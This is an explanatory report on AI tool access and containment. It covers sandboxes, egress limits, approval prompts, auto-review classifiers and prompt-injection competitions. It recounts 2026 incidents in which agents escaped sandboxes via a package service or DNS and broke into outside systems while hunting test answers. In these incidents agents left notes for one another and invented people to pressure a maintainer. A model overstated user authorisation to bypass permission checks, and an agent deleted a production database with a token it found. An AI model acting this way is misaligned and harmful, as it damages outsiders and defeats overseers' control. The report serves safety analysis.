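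### Cached pages, live pages and private data

ChatGPT has an optional setting, Lockdown Mode, for people who handle sensitive data. It turns off deep research and limits browsing to cached (stored) copies of pages, so that no live requests leave the network OpenAI controls. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a cached page can still contain a prompt injection that distorts the answer. The setting is meant to keep private data from reaching the attacker. Willison (2026) reviewed it favourably when OpenAI began offering it to personal accounts in June.

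The table compares three kinds of read-only access, counting only leaks through browsing:

| Access | Can hostile text get in? | Can a request carry data to an outsider? | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached index only | Yes, in a stored page | No | Nothing |
| Live web | Yes | Yes | The user's question and anything else in the conversation |
| Live web and private accounts | Yes, including by email | Yes | The conversation and whatever the system can read in the accounts |

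Letting a model fetch live pages instead of cached ones gives it a way to send data out, but there is often little to steal. The question itself can be sensitive, for example if a company is researching a takeover, and users sometimes paste confidential text into a conversation. Connecting a mailbox adds much more risk, because an attacker can reach the model directly by email and the model can read years of correspondence. If the model can search only a cached index, a hostile email could still distort its summary of the mailbox, but the model could not send the contents out by browsing.

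OpenAI also departs from the order of the tiers in its advice to administrators about connected apps. It rates reading from an untrusted app as high risk, but writing to a trusted app as only medium risk, as long as no malicious outsider can see the result.

Removing write access prevents some leaks. Willison describes an attack on a coding agent connected to a customer-support database, in which a hostile support ticket could make the agent copy secret access tokens into a message that the attacker could read. A read-only connection would have prevented this because the agent could not have added the message, but it would not have stopped the agent from reading the tokens and sending them out through a browser.

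The most important distinction within this tier is whether a system that can read private data can also send live requests to servers that outsiders control. Willison's "lethal trifecta" includes a third element, exposure to untrusted content, but nearly every system that reads the web or a mailbox has that exposure. Filtering out hostile text is also unreliable. OpenAI considers detecting a well-made prompt injection as hard as detecting a lie. A developer can block outgoing requests without judging any text.

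Classifying a system by its highest-tier tool misses this distinction. A mailbox reader and a web browser that only opens pages are both tier 1 tools, so a system with both is in tier 1, as is a chatbot that looks up train times.

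## Code execution in a sandbox

Tier 2 lets a model write and run programs. It ranks just above search because the programs run in a sandbox and should have no effect outside it. That ranking depends on how well the sandbox works. In 2026, agents from several companies escaped their sandboxes or turned out to be running in ones that nobody had sealed.

### What a sandbox isolates

An ordinary program has most of the powers of the person who started it. It can read their documents, stop their other programs, contact any website and use their saved passwords. A sandbox takes away some or all of these powers:

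- Files. The program sees a separate set of files, usually an empty workspace plus whatever the user uploads.
- Processes. It can't see or interfere with programs outside the sandbox, and it gets a fixed share of memory and processor time.
- Network. Depending on the settings, it can contact nothing, a short list of addresses, or anything at all.
- Credentials. The operator keeps passwords and access tokens outside, so the program can't act on anyone's account.

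Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) separates an agent's risk into how likely it is to fail and how much damage a failure could do. Better training mainly reduces the likelihood of failure, while a sandbox limits the damage.

Most sandboxes are either containers or virtual machines. A container is a walled-off part of a running operating system. All the containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and hardware, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape its container and reach the rest of the machine. A virtual machine imitates a complete computer and has its own kernel. A program that takes over that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart, which usually gives an attacker fewer ways to break out than a shared kernel does.

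Virtual machines have traditionally needed more memory and started more slowly, so developers now often use stripped-down versions called microVMs. Docker, the company that popularised containers, chose microVMs for its cloud sandboxes for coding agents, according to InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026).

With either design, the operator decides whether a program can use the internet. A virtual machine can have an open connection, and a simple container can be cut off completely. The security engineer akingscote (2026), in *Sandboxing and AI*, describes sandboxing as a balance between restricting an agent's permissions and still letting it do many privileged things.

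### The same tool in different sandboxes

The word "sandboxed" describes the environment in which code runs, and the tool itself may be identical whether or not the operator actually isolates that environment. Developers use the word for quite different arrangements. Anthropic's code execution container has no internet access. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a "code sandbox" in which models could download software from the web. OpenAI's test sandboxes had no internet access for some tasks, but models could install software from an internal server. An auditor who read only the lists of tools could easily put all three in tier 2.

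*The AI escape is a red herring* (Whiteley, 2026) argues that the real problem behind the year's incidents is that people can't tell a good sandbox from a bad one.

### Why reasoning systems run code

A language model does arithmetic by predicting digits, which works for short sums and becomes unreliable for long ones. If it writes the sum as a line of Python instead, the computer returns the exact answer.

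In data analysis, a spreadsheet with 200,000 rows may not fit in a model's context, but the model can write a few lines of code that read the file and print the median. In mathematics, a model can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean and run a checker that accepts it only if every step follows from the ones before. If the checker rejects a step, the model reads the error message and tries again. Without code execution, the model could still write the proof but couldn't check it this way.

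None of this needs a network connection once the software is installed. A policy that allowed strong reasoning but restricted independent action would therefore have reason to permit at least this much.

### The LLM-in-Sandbox experiment

Cheng and colleagues tested whether a sandbox also helps with work that isn't programming. Seven models answered questions either directly or by working in a Linux container with Python, scientific libraries and three tools, for running shell commands, editing files and declaring the task finished. In the container, a model kept calling tools until it finished or reached a turn limit, and it saved its answer in a file.

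The researchers left out subject-specific software on purpose. Commercial agents combine a computer with many other features, so it is hard to know which of them improves performance. With this bare setup, any improvement probably came from the computer.

The questions covered six areas. The table shows how scores changed, in percentage points, when models had the sandbox:

| Area | Models that improved, out of 7 | Largest gain | Largest loss |
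|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6 | 15.5 | 13.5 |
| Physics | 7 | 7.6 | none |
| Chemistry | 6 | 14.4 | 7.1 |
| Biomedicine | 4 | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| Questions about long documents | 6 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| Following precise instructions | 5 | 14.4 | 11.7 |

Scores rose in 34 of the 42 combinations of model and area. Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models benefit consistently, which slightly overstates the results. GPT-5 gained 10.1 points in mathematics but lost 6.8 in biomedicine, and MiniMax-M2 lost 11.7 points on following instructions.

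The models used the sandbox differently depending on the task. In mathematics, 43% of the stronger models' turns involved computation, often to check an answer. One instruction task required three sentences about medieval history with the same number of characters and no words in common. One model wrote a program that tried combinations of phrases and found 363 sets that met both conditions. For long documents, models searched the files for relevant passages instead of reading everything, which cut one model's token use from about 103,000 per question to 13,000.

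The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, did worse with the sandbox than without it in four of the six areas. It took nearly twice as many turns as the other models and rarely did anything useful with them. After Cheng and colleagues trained it in the sandbox on general reading tasks, its mathematics score rose from 32.5% to 53.3% with the sandbox and from 46% to 51% without it.

The main limitation for ranking tools is that these sandboxes had internet access. The researchers reworded questions so that models couldn't simply look up the answers, and they checked a sample of the work by hand. But the scores don't show how much of the gain would remain in an offline sandbox. Mathematics would probably lose little, but chemistry might lose more because models spent 18% of their turns there on outside resources. One model, for example, downloaded a program that converts compound names into molecular structures.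 An operator could install such programs in advance, at least for subjects it can predict. The seven models date from 2025, so the exact gains may differ for current models.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit flaws in software, and the agents ended up breaking into Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran in sandboxes without internet access, and OpenAI intended them to work separately. They could install software from an OpenAI-hosted package service, which had its own internet connection.

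Agents got out of the sandbox through the package service. During training in May, they began leaving notes for one another on it and found a way to make it contact the internet for them. By 4 July, their activity had crashed it. OpenAI finished rebuilding the service on 8 July, and agents were back online the same day. Over the following days, they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, copied a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for its internal messaging. They also took over an application that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents affected Hugging Face and four other services.

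The agents were looking for the answers to their test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes. Most of the agents already had an answer that OpenAI's grading would have accepted, but they kept looking because they had read online about a stricter version of the grading. Some agents that found the notes refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

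OpenAI names several causes. Training had rewarded some forms of cheating, the agents rarely gave up on impossible tasks, and they trusted instructions from one another. The package service had unknown flaws, and OpenAI had left off the safeguards it uses in public products, including monitoring of the models' written reasoning. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

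People also missed warnings. One OpenAI team saw an agent using the internet in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), the cryptographer Green adds that OpenAI rebuilt the package service without fixing a flaw in its operating system that had been public for weeks.

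Afterwards, OpenAI quarantined the model most responsible and paused some training for two weeks. It began rebuilding its network so that compromising one service would no longer be enough to reach the internet. It also required monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning when they use tools in training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

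### Anthropic's models and three organisations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of those runs, Claude broke into the real systems of three outside organisations.

In the tests, Claude had to break into a fictional company and find a hidden piece of text. The machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that ran the environment, although the prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access.

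In four runs, Claude attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, extracted credentials, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, it published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour, and Claude used credentials stolen from one of them to get further into a security company. In the last run, it scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Claude used only basic techniques, unlike OpenAI's agents.

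The three models involved responded differently to signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that it was in a live system and continued. Mythos 5 considered early on that its targets might be real but rejected the idea, partly because the systems showed the year 2026, which it took as proof of a simulation. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

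Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, and it plans continuous monitoring and stricter checks on outside testers. It also thinks a clearer prompt might have prevented the incidents. That seems plausible, but a prompt can easily be wrong about the environment. For example, Cheng and colleagues told their models that they were in a safe, isolated space, but those models also had internet access.

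### The UK AI Security Institute's test runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately left the internet connection open. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute wanted to measure what a capable human attacker could do with these models, and such an attacker would have internet access. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

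AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says it was narrowly avoided in several cases.

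GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the 19 actions, both in a single run. Mythos 5 took the other 17 in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. These runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used them.

AISI attributes the behaviour to persistence on a hard task, and some prompts contained errors that made the task look impossible to complete legitimately. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and the runs were not monitored as they happened. AISI's general security monitoring eventually raised an alert, and staff ended every run within an hour. AISI now requires a justification for any internet access in its tests and is adding detailed network controls and monitoring that can block an action in real time.

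### Other incidents in 2026

Irregular's configuration error also let OpenAI's models reach the public internet during tests. In August, Meta disclosed that a model in development had hacked an outside system after an independent tester made a similar mistake (Rep. Lieu's office, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026).

OpenAI also paused a pre-release model in July after it left a sandbox and posted to GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In a post about long-running models, OpenAI warns that each step an agent takes can look acceptable while the whole sequence produces a result nobody would have approved.

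Another escape followed on 20 September, during a harmless task. The agent had to identify the author of a blog post, according to Cornelißen's *OpenAI stoppt erneut* (2026). Its search tool found nothing useful, and the sandbox blocked direct requests to search engines. The agent then reached a public chatbot through DNS, the system that looks up the numerical addresses behind website names. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October.

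### Configuration errors or weak containment

One reading of these incidents is that people made configuration errors and the tier itself is sound. Code in a properly closed sandbox would have harmed nobody. The alternative is that the tier is only as safe as its containment, and that capable models can defeat containment that looks adequate. The four best-documented cases don't all point the same way:

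| Incident | Network access the operator intended | How agents got online |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | An internal package service only | Unknown flaws in that service |
| Anthropic | None | A connection left open by mistake |
| AISI | The open internet | The permitted connection |
| OpenAI, September | No open internet | An overlooked path through DNS |

Configuration explains the Anthropic and AISI cases well. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that Anthropic's models didn't technically escape, and AISI says explicitly that its agents didn't either. A system with an open connection was never in tier 2, so its behaviour is not evidence against closed sandboxes.

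This defence keeps the definition of the tier intact but makes it harder to apply. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the connection was open. The earliest incidents date from April, and Anthropic found them in late July. For about three months, either company would have told anyone who asked, in good faith, that these systems were offline. A regulator relying on a developer's description would have put the systems in the wrong tier.

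Configuration explains much less of OpenAI's July incident. OpenAI had tested its sandbox and allowed one narrow connection, and the agents got through by finding previously unknown flaws. A defender of the tier could reply, with some justification, that connecting the package service to the internet was the mistake, and that ignored alerts and an unpatched flaw made it worse. But OpenAI rebuilt the service and lost control of it again on the same day. In September, an agent found a different path, after upgrades that *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) describes as insufficient. If every path a model discovers is later counted as a configuration error, no incident could ever show that the tier is unsafe.

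Escapes seem rare in ordinary use. Anthropic found six bad runs in 141,006, and most of the year's documented cases occurred in hacking tests with safeguards switched off. When OpenAI later reran its test with ChatGPT's harness and system prompt, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. However, the September task was unrelated to hacking, so containing only cybersecurity tests would not be enough.

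The containment reading is therefore more convincing for the strongest models. A weaker model that adds up a spreadsheet in an offline container is about as safe as the ranking implies. The same container might not hold a model that can find new flaws in it. AISI admits that it once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. An operator who installs a stronger model should retest the sandbox, even if it passed inspection with the previous model.

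### OpenAI's decision to train offline

On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it had moved the training of its most advanced, or "frontier", models into offline environments. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, links the decision to the series of incidents. The policy will last until safeguards improve enough to justify more access, according to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026). The drawback is that a live connection is useful for teaching models to browse the web.

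OpenAI also now expects a sandbox's limits to hold even if an agent makes a sustained and sophisticated attempt to break them. To test this, OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new boundaries. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists results including escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between tasks that should have been isolated. IANS quotes OpenAI as saying that the attacks uncovered both unknown software flaws and misconfigurations, so each reading was partly right.

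In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* made sandboxing the main protection during research, with other safeguards taking over once staff or customers use a model. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a training job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, down from two and a half hours in September, provided that the mechanism works when needed.

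This policy covers models in development, which OpenAI notes may not have finished their safety training. Customers use models that have, so the policy doesn't imply that every product with a code interpreter should be offline. But OpenAI must think an internet connection carries a serious risk if it gives up a useful training method to avoid one.

### Whether egress is the right boundary

Outbound internet access is the best single dividing line within this tier. Suppose a company uploads its payroll to a code interpreter. In an offline sandbox, a faulty or manipulated model can miscalculate the average salary or ruin its own copy of the file. With internet access, it can also send everyone's salary to a stranger, attack other computers, and use code to do what many tools it wasn't given would let it do. In the Hugging Face, Anthropic and AISI cases, agents harmed or targeted outsiders only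 after they could reach the internet.

"No internet access" is too weak a test, because OpenAI's agents officially had none but could contact a server that was connected to the internet. An inspector would also have to check what each permitted server can contact. Internal connections matter too, since the agents used the package service to exchange notes and later took over one of OpenAI's own clusters. A stricter rule would allow no connections out of the sandbox, and the operator would install any necessary software beforehand.

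Keeping credentials out of the sandbox also helps, but it offers less protection if the sandbox is connected to the internet, because an agent may find other credentials online. OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that people had exposed on the public internet. Without a connection, a program can do little with a password for an online account.

Even a strict egress rule would leave two ways out of the sandbox. A model might break out of the virtual machine, as OpenAI's tests showed, or a person might download a script the model wrote and run it on their own computer. The second is much more ordinary, and most users of a code interpreter would consider it the purpose of the tool.

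Many users will want an internet connection so that a model can install software, fetch current data and test a website. For them, it is reasonable to justify and limit each connection, as AISI does, but the resulting system is still not equivalent to an offline one. An interpreter with open internet access belongs no lower than the computer-control tools in tier 3, even if its operator calls it sandboxed.

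## Control of files and computers

A tier 3 agent works on a machine that somebody already uses. If code in a sandbox ruins a spreadsheet, the user still has the original. On the user's laptop, the agent may be editing the original, and the laptop also holds saved passwords, private messages and connections to other computers.

Agents control files and computers in three main ways. A file editor lets them create, change and delete documents. A shell lets them run any command the user could type, including commands that edit files. With screen control, the harness sends the model a screenshot, and the model replies with an action, such as a click at a given point. The harness carries out the action and sends a new screenshot. Screen control is slow, but it works with programs that other software cannot operate directly, such as an old hotel booking system.

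### Why a logged-in browser is different

An agent whose browser has no saved logins can read public pages and fill in forms, which puts it only a little above tier 1.

When a person logs in to a site, the site gives the browser a cookie, a short piece of text that the browser attaches to every later request. The site uses the cookie to identify the user and doesn't check who is at the keyboard. An agent using the same browser can therefore use every account the user is logged in to. It doesn't need passwords, and it usually doesn't need a new security code if the user entered one earlier that day.

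Suppose someone asks an agent to find a cheap hotel, using a browser that is logged in to their email, their bank and their employer's payroll system. The task requires none of these accounts, but the agent can open any of them by entering an address. The mailbox may matter most because many sites send password-reset links by email, so an agent that can read it can often get into accounts where the user wasn't logged in. The bank may ask for a new confirmation before it transfers money, but that protection depends on the bank.

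A logged-in browser also lets an agent act above the browser's own tier. The agent can send messages through webmail and make payments at a shop that has a saved card, so a system whose only tool is a tier 3 browser can have tier 4 and tier 5 effects. An operator can avoid much of this by giving the agent a separate browser profile that is logged in only to the accounts it needs.

According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, when Claude Code uses its Chrome extension, the automatic mode described below blocks browser actions that could send page content, cookies or credentials to a different site. This helps prevent data theft, but it does less to prevent harm within a single site, such as deleting a year of email, because no data leaves the site.

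### The levels that coding agents already enforce

Developers of coding agents have had to divide this tier up for practical reasons. Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, both offer roughly three levels of access:

| Level | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The agent can read files. Edits, commands and network access need approval. | In plan mode, the agent can read files and run commands to explore, but normally cannot edit the source files until the user approves a plan. |
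| Write within the project folder | The agent can edit files and run commands in the folder. Edits elsewhere and network access need approval. | In accept-edits mode, the agent can edit files in the folder and run common file commands there, such as copy and delete. Most other commands need approval. |
| Full access | There is no sandbox and there are no approvals. | In bypass mode, nearly everything runs at once. A few prompts remain, for example before a command that would delete the user's home directory. |

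Claude Code has a manual mode, in which it asks the user before most edits, shell commands and network requests, and an automatic mode, in which a second model reviews actions.

The agent can have the same shell tool at all three levels of Codex. What changes is how far a command can reach.

Both companies treat the project folder as fairly safe because developers usually keep it under version control, a system that stores earlier versions of each file. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex recommends the middle level when it starts in a folder with version control and read-only otherwise. Even at the middle level, Codex cannot write to the hidden folder that stores the earlier versions, because damage to that folder could make the agent's mistakes impossible to undo. Claude Code has a longer list of protected files, including scripts that run whenever the user opens a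 terminal. By editing one of these scripts, an agent could make a command run later without any permission check.

The most important difference between Codex and Claude Code is what enforces their limits. On the user's own machine, Codex relies on the operating system. It uses Seatbelt on macOS and a combination of Bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux. Bubblewrap restricts which files a program can see, and seccomp restricts which requests it can make to the kernel. Claude Code's permission modes are checks in the harness, which decides whether to run a command, ask the user or refuse. Claude Code also has a separate operating-system sandbox for shell commands, which users can combine with any of the main modes.

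Suppose an agent writes a Python script that mistakenly deletes everything in the user's home directory. At Codex's middle level, the operating system blocks every deletion outside the project folder, whatever the script contains. In Claude Code's manual mode, the harness shows the user a request to run the script. If the user approves it without opening the file, the script runs with all of the user's permissions and can delete everything in the directory, unless the separate sandbox is on.

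Harness checks are easier to adapt to a particular task but more likely to miss something. Claude Code checks "rm" and "rmdir", the standard commands for deleting files and folders, and stops those that target important directories. Anthropic warns that the check can miss some commands, that other programs can delete the same directories, and that the check doesn't replace a control in the operating system. A sandbox also has gaps, because a command running inside it can still delete the project folder.

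An agent may also work around checks in its own harness. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's system card for the two models, notes that Mythos 5.1 sometimes got around broken permission checks by overstating what the user had authorised. In fewer than 0.01% of cases, it started other agents with their permission checks switched off. Claude Code's automatic mode now blocks that last action by default.

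Both products let users choose full access, though both companies recommend it only inside some other form of isolation. An organisation can remove this option. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the company does so for its own use of Codex, allowing only the read-only and project-folder levels and no open-ended internet access.

### How approval prompts wear users down

At every level except full access, a person or a stand-in must decide whether to allow actions that go beyond that level. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

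A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the commands, because most commands are harmless. Anthropic compares this rate with how users respond to Claude's plans, which they reject 39% of the time. The difference suggests that people may read commands less carefully, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with than a command that lists some files.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers is better evidence. The testers worked on a coding task in an environment built for the study. They knew someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

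These testers were not risking their own code, and a developer responsible for a hospital's database would probably read more carefully. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. But even if real users rejected three times as many dangerous commands, they would still approve more than half of them.

Many users also turn off approval prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow every Python or JavaScript program, which in practice allows almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

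OpenAI noticed the same habits among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox. One settings file always allowed Codex to start another copy of Codex with no restrictions. Strict limits can therefore make a system less safe if they annoy people enough to switch to full access.

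### Letting a model approve actions

Both companies have responded by having a model do most of the reviewing. Claude Code's version is called auto mode. It became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and Team plans in August 2026, and later versions of Claude Code use it by default in interactive sessions on nearly all accounts. With some exceptions, an action goes through these steps:

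1. The harness applies any rules the user or employer has set. It ignores rules so broad that they would let the agent run arbitrary code.
2. It allows actions that only read, and edits inside the project folder.
3. It sends everything else to a classifier, a separate model that decides whether to allow the action.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and can look for a safer method or ask the user.
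5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user.

So the classifier mostly replaces the person, and a person comes in only when the agent asks or keeps getting blocked.

In the original design, the classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. If it decides to block, it examines the action again with written reasoning. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff, this second check cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also let through a larger number of dangerous actions. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not see the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the results of tools, which might contain a prompt injection.

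Codex has a similar feature, Auto-review, but its reviewer checks only actions that already need approval, such as leaving the sandbox. In OpenAI's illustration of its internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and rejects seven, three of which end with a question to the user.

The companies have published these error rates:

| Reviewer | Dangerous actions in the test | Share missed |
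|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, original version | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% |
| Claude Code, original version | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | 1,053 dangerous commands from the study of testers | 11% |
| Codex | Synthetic actions that went beyond the user's request | 9.7% |
| Codex | Synthetic prompt injections to run code or leak data | 0.7% |

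The tests differ too much to rank the two products. The 17% is also based on about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of those misses, the classifier detected the danger but treated the action as one the user had approved. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) may not want the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

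In the study of testers, auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people blocked six that auto mode allowed. This is strong evidence for the classifier, at least against commands as obviously dangerous as these. Together, the two would still have missed 110 of the 1,053 commands.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

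Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. Trębacz and colleagues report that red-teamers, people hired to attack the system, misled the reviewer into approving commands, and that the reviewer isn't designed to catch a model that is deliberately hiding its intentions.

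The consequences of wrongly allowing an action depend on what else limits the agent. If Codex's reviewer wrongly approves a request, only that action runs outside the sandbox, and later actions start inside it again. If Claude Code's classifier wrongly allows a command while the separate sandbox is off, nothing else on the machine limits what the command can do.

On Feng and colleagues' scale, switching a coding agent from manual to auto mode changes the user's role from approver to something close to observer.

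### The deletion of PocketOS's database

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car rental businesses. A production system is the live one customers use, and a staging system is a copy for testing changes. The agent was part of Cursor, a code editor, and ran on Claude Opus 4.6.

The company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives this sequence of events:

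1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging system when it ran into a problem with a credential.
2. It decided to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
3. It searched for an access token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains.
4. It sent Railway one request to delete the volume, which turned out to hold the production database and its backups.

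The deletion took nine seconds. When customers arrived to collect cars the next morning, the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway later recovered the deleted data, apparently in full.

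Crane calls the agent's explanation a confession. In it, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging system. That may be true, but the explanation is weak evidence because the model produced it after the deletion, in answer to an accusing question.

Nobody had given the agent a tool for deleting databases. Its permissions, the actions it could take directly, included reading files, running shell commands and using the internet. Its authority, everything it could bring about through those permissions, included deleting PocketOS's production data, because it could read a file containing a token that allowed this. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which gives Railway's account, Abdelwahab says the token had the broadest access Railway offers. Crane complains that Railway had no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab says it did, including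 tokens for a single environment such as staging, but admits that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

A rule against writing outside the project folder would not have saved the database, because the agent did the damage with a web request, which didn't require changing any file. A network boundary would have saved it, because the request would have failed in an offline tier 2 sandbox. The token probably wouldn't have been in the sandbox either. Codex's default settings would also have stopped the request until someone approved it. But the request identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, so a tired user could easily have approved it without realising that it would affect the production system.

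Auto mode might have blocked the deletion too. Its rules cover searching for credentials and deleting stored data that the agent didn't create. But a classifier can miss such an action, whereas a token restricted to the staging system could not have deleted production data, whatever the agent's instructions. Railway could also have prevented the immediate loss. Its website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that users could undo them, but the older programming interface that the agent used did not. Railway has since added the delay to that interface.

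PocketOS doesn't appear to be an isolated case. Anthropic's internal log of incidents includes an agent that started searching settings files for other tokens after a login error, and another that tried to change the structure of a production database. Both agents went further than the user wanted while trying to finish their tasks, and no attacker had misled them.

### How often attackers succeed against different agents

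Attackers can also cause this kind of damage on purpose. In late 2025, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, held a public competition with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that, over about three weeks, 464 people made roughly 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models.

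The participants faced three kinds of agent. Tool-use agents had specific functions for areas such as shopping, healthcare and finance. Coding agents worked in software projects, where they could run commands and change code. Computer-use agents used a screen, mouse and keyboard. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a hostile email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it.

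| Kind of agent | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Tool use | 4.82% |
| Computer use | 3.13% |
| Coding | 2.51% |

Agents with a shell or control of a screen were, on average, harder to hijack than agents with specific functions, but this wasn't true for every model. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time when it operated a screen and 8.9% of the time when it used specific functions. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rates were 1.1% and 0.6%.

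Dziemian and colleagues consider their rates an upper limit for single-exchange attacks, since participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. They suggest that the models did best in coding because its scenarios came from real transcripts and may have resembled the models' safety training. Three models couldn't process images and were left out of the computer-use scenarios, which also makes the averages less comparable.

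Success rates varied more by model than by kind of agent. They ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 17-fold difference, while the highest average for a kind of agent was less than twice the lowest. A classification based only on tools would miss the variation between models.

All of those models date from 2025. Gray Swan has repeated the competition, with rounds up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, also give rates for each kind of agent. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists these:

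| Model | Computer use, one attempt | Browser, no added safeguards | Browser, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 80.4% | 7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 55.4% | 4.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0% |

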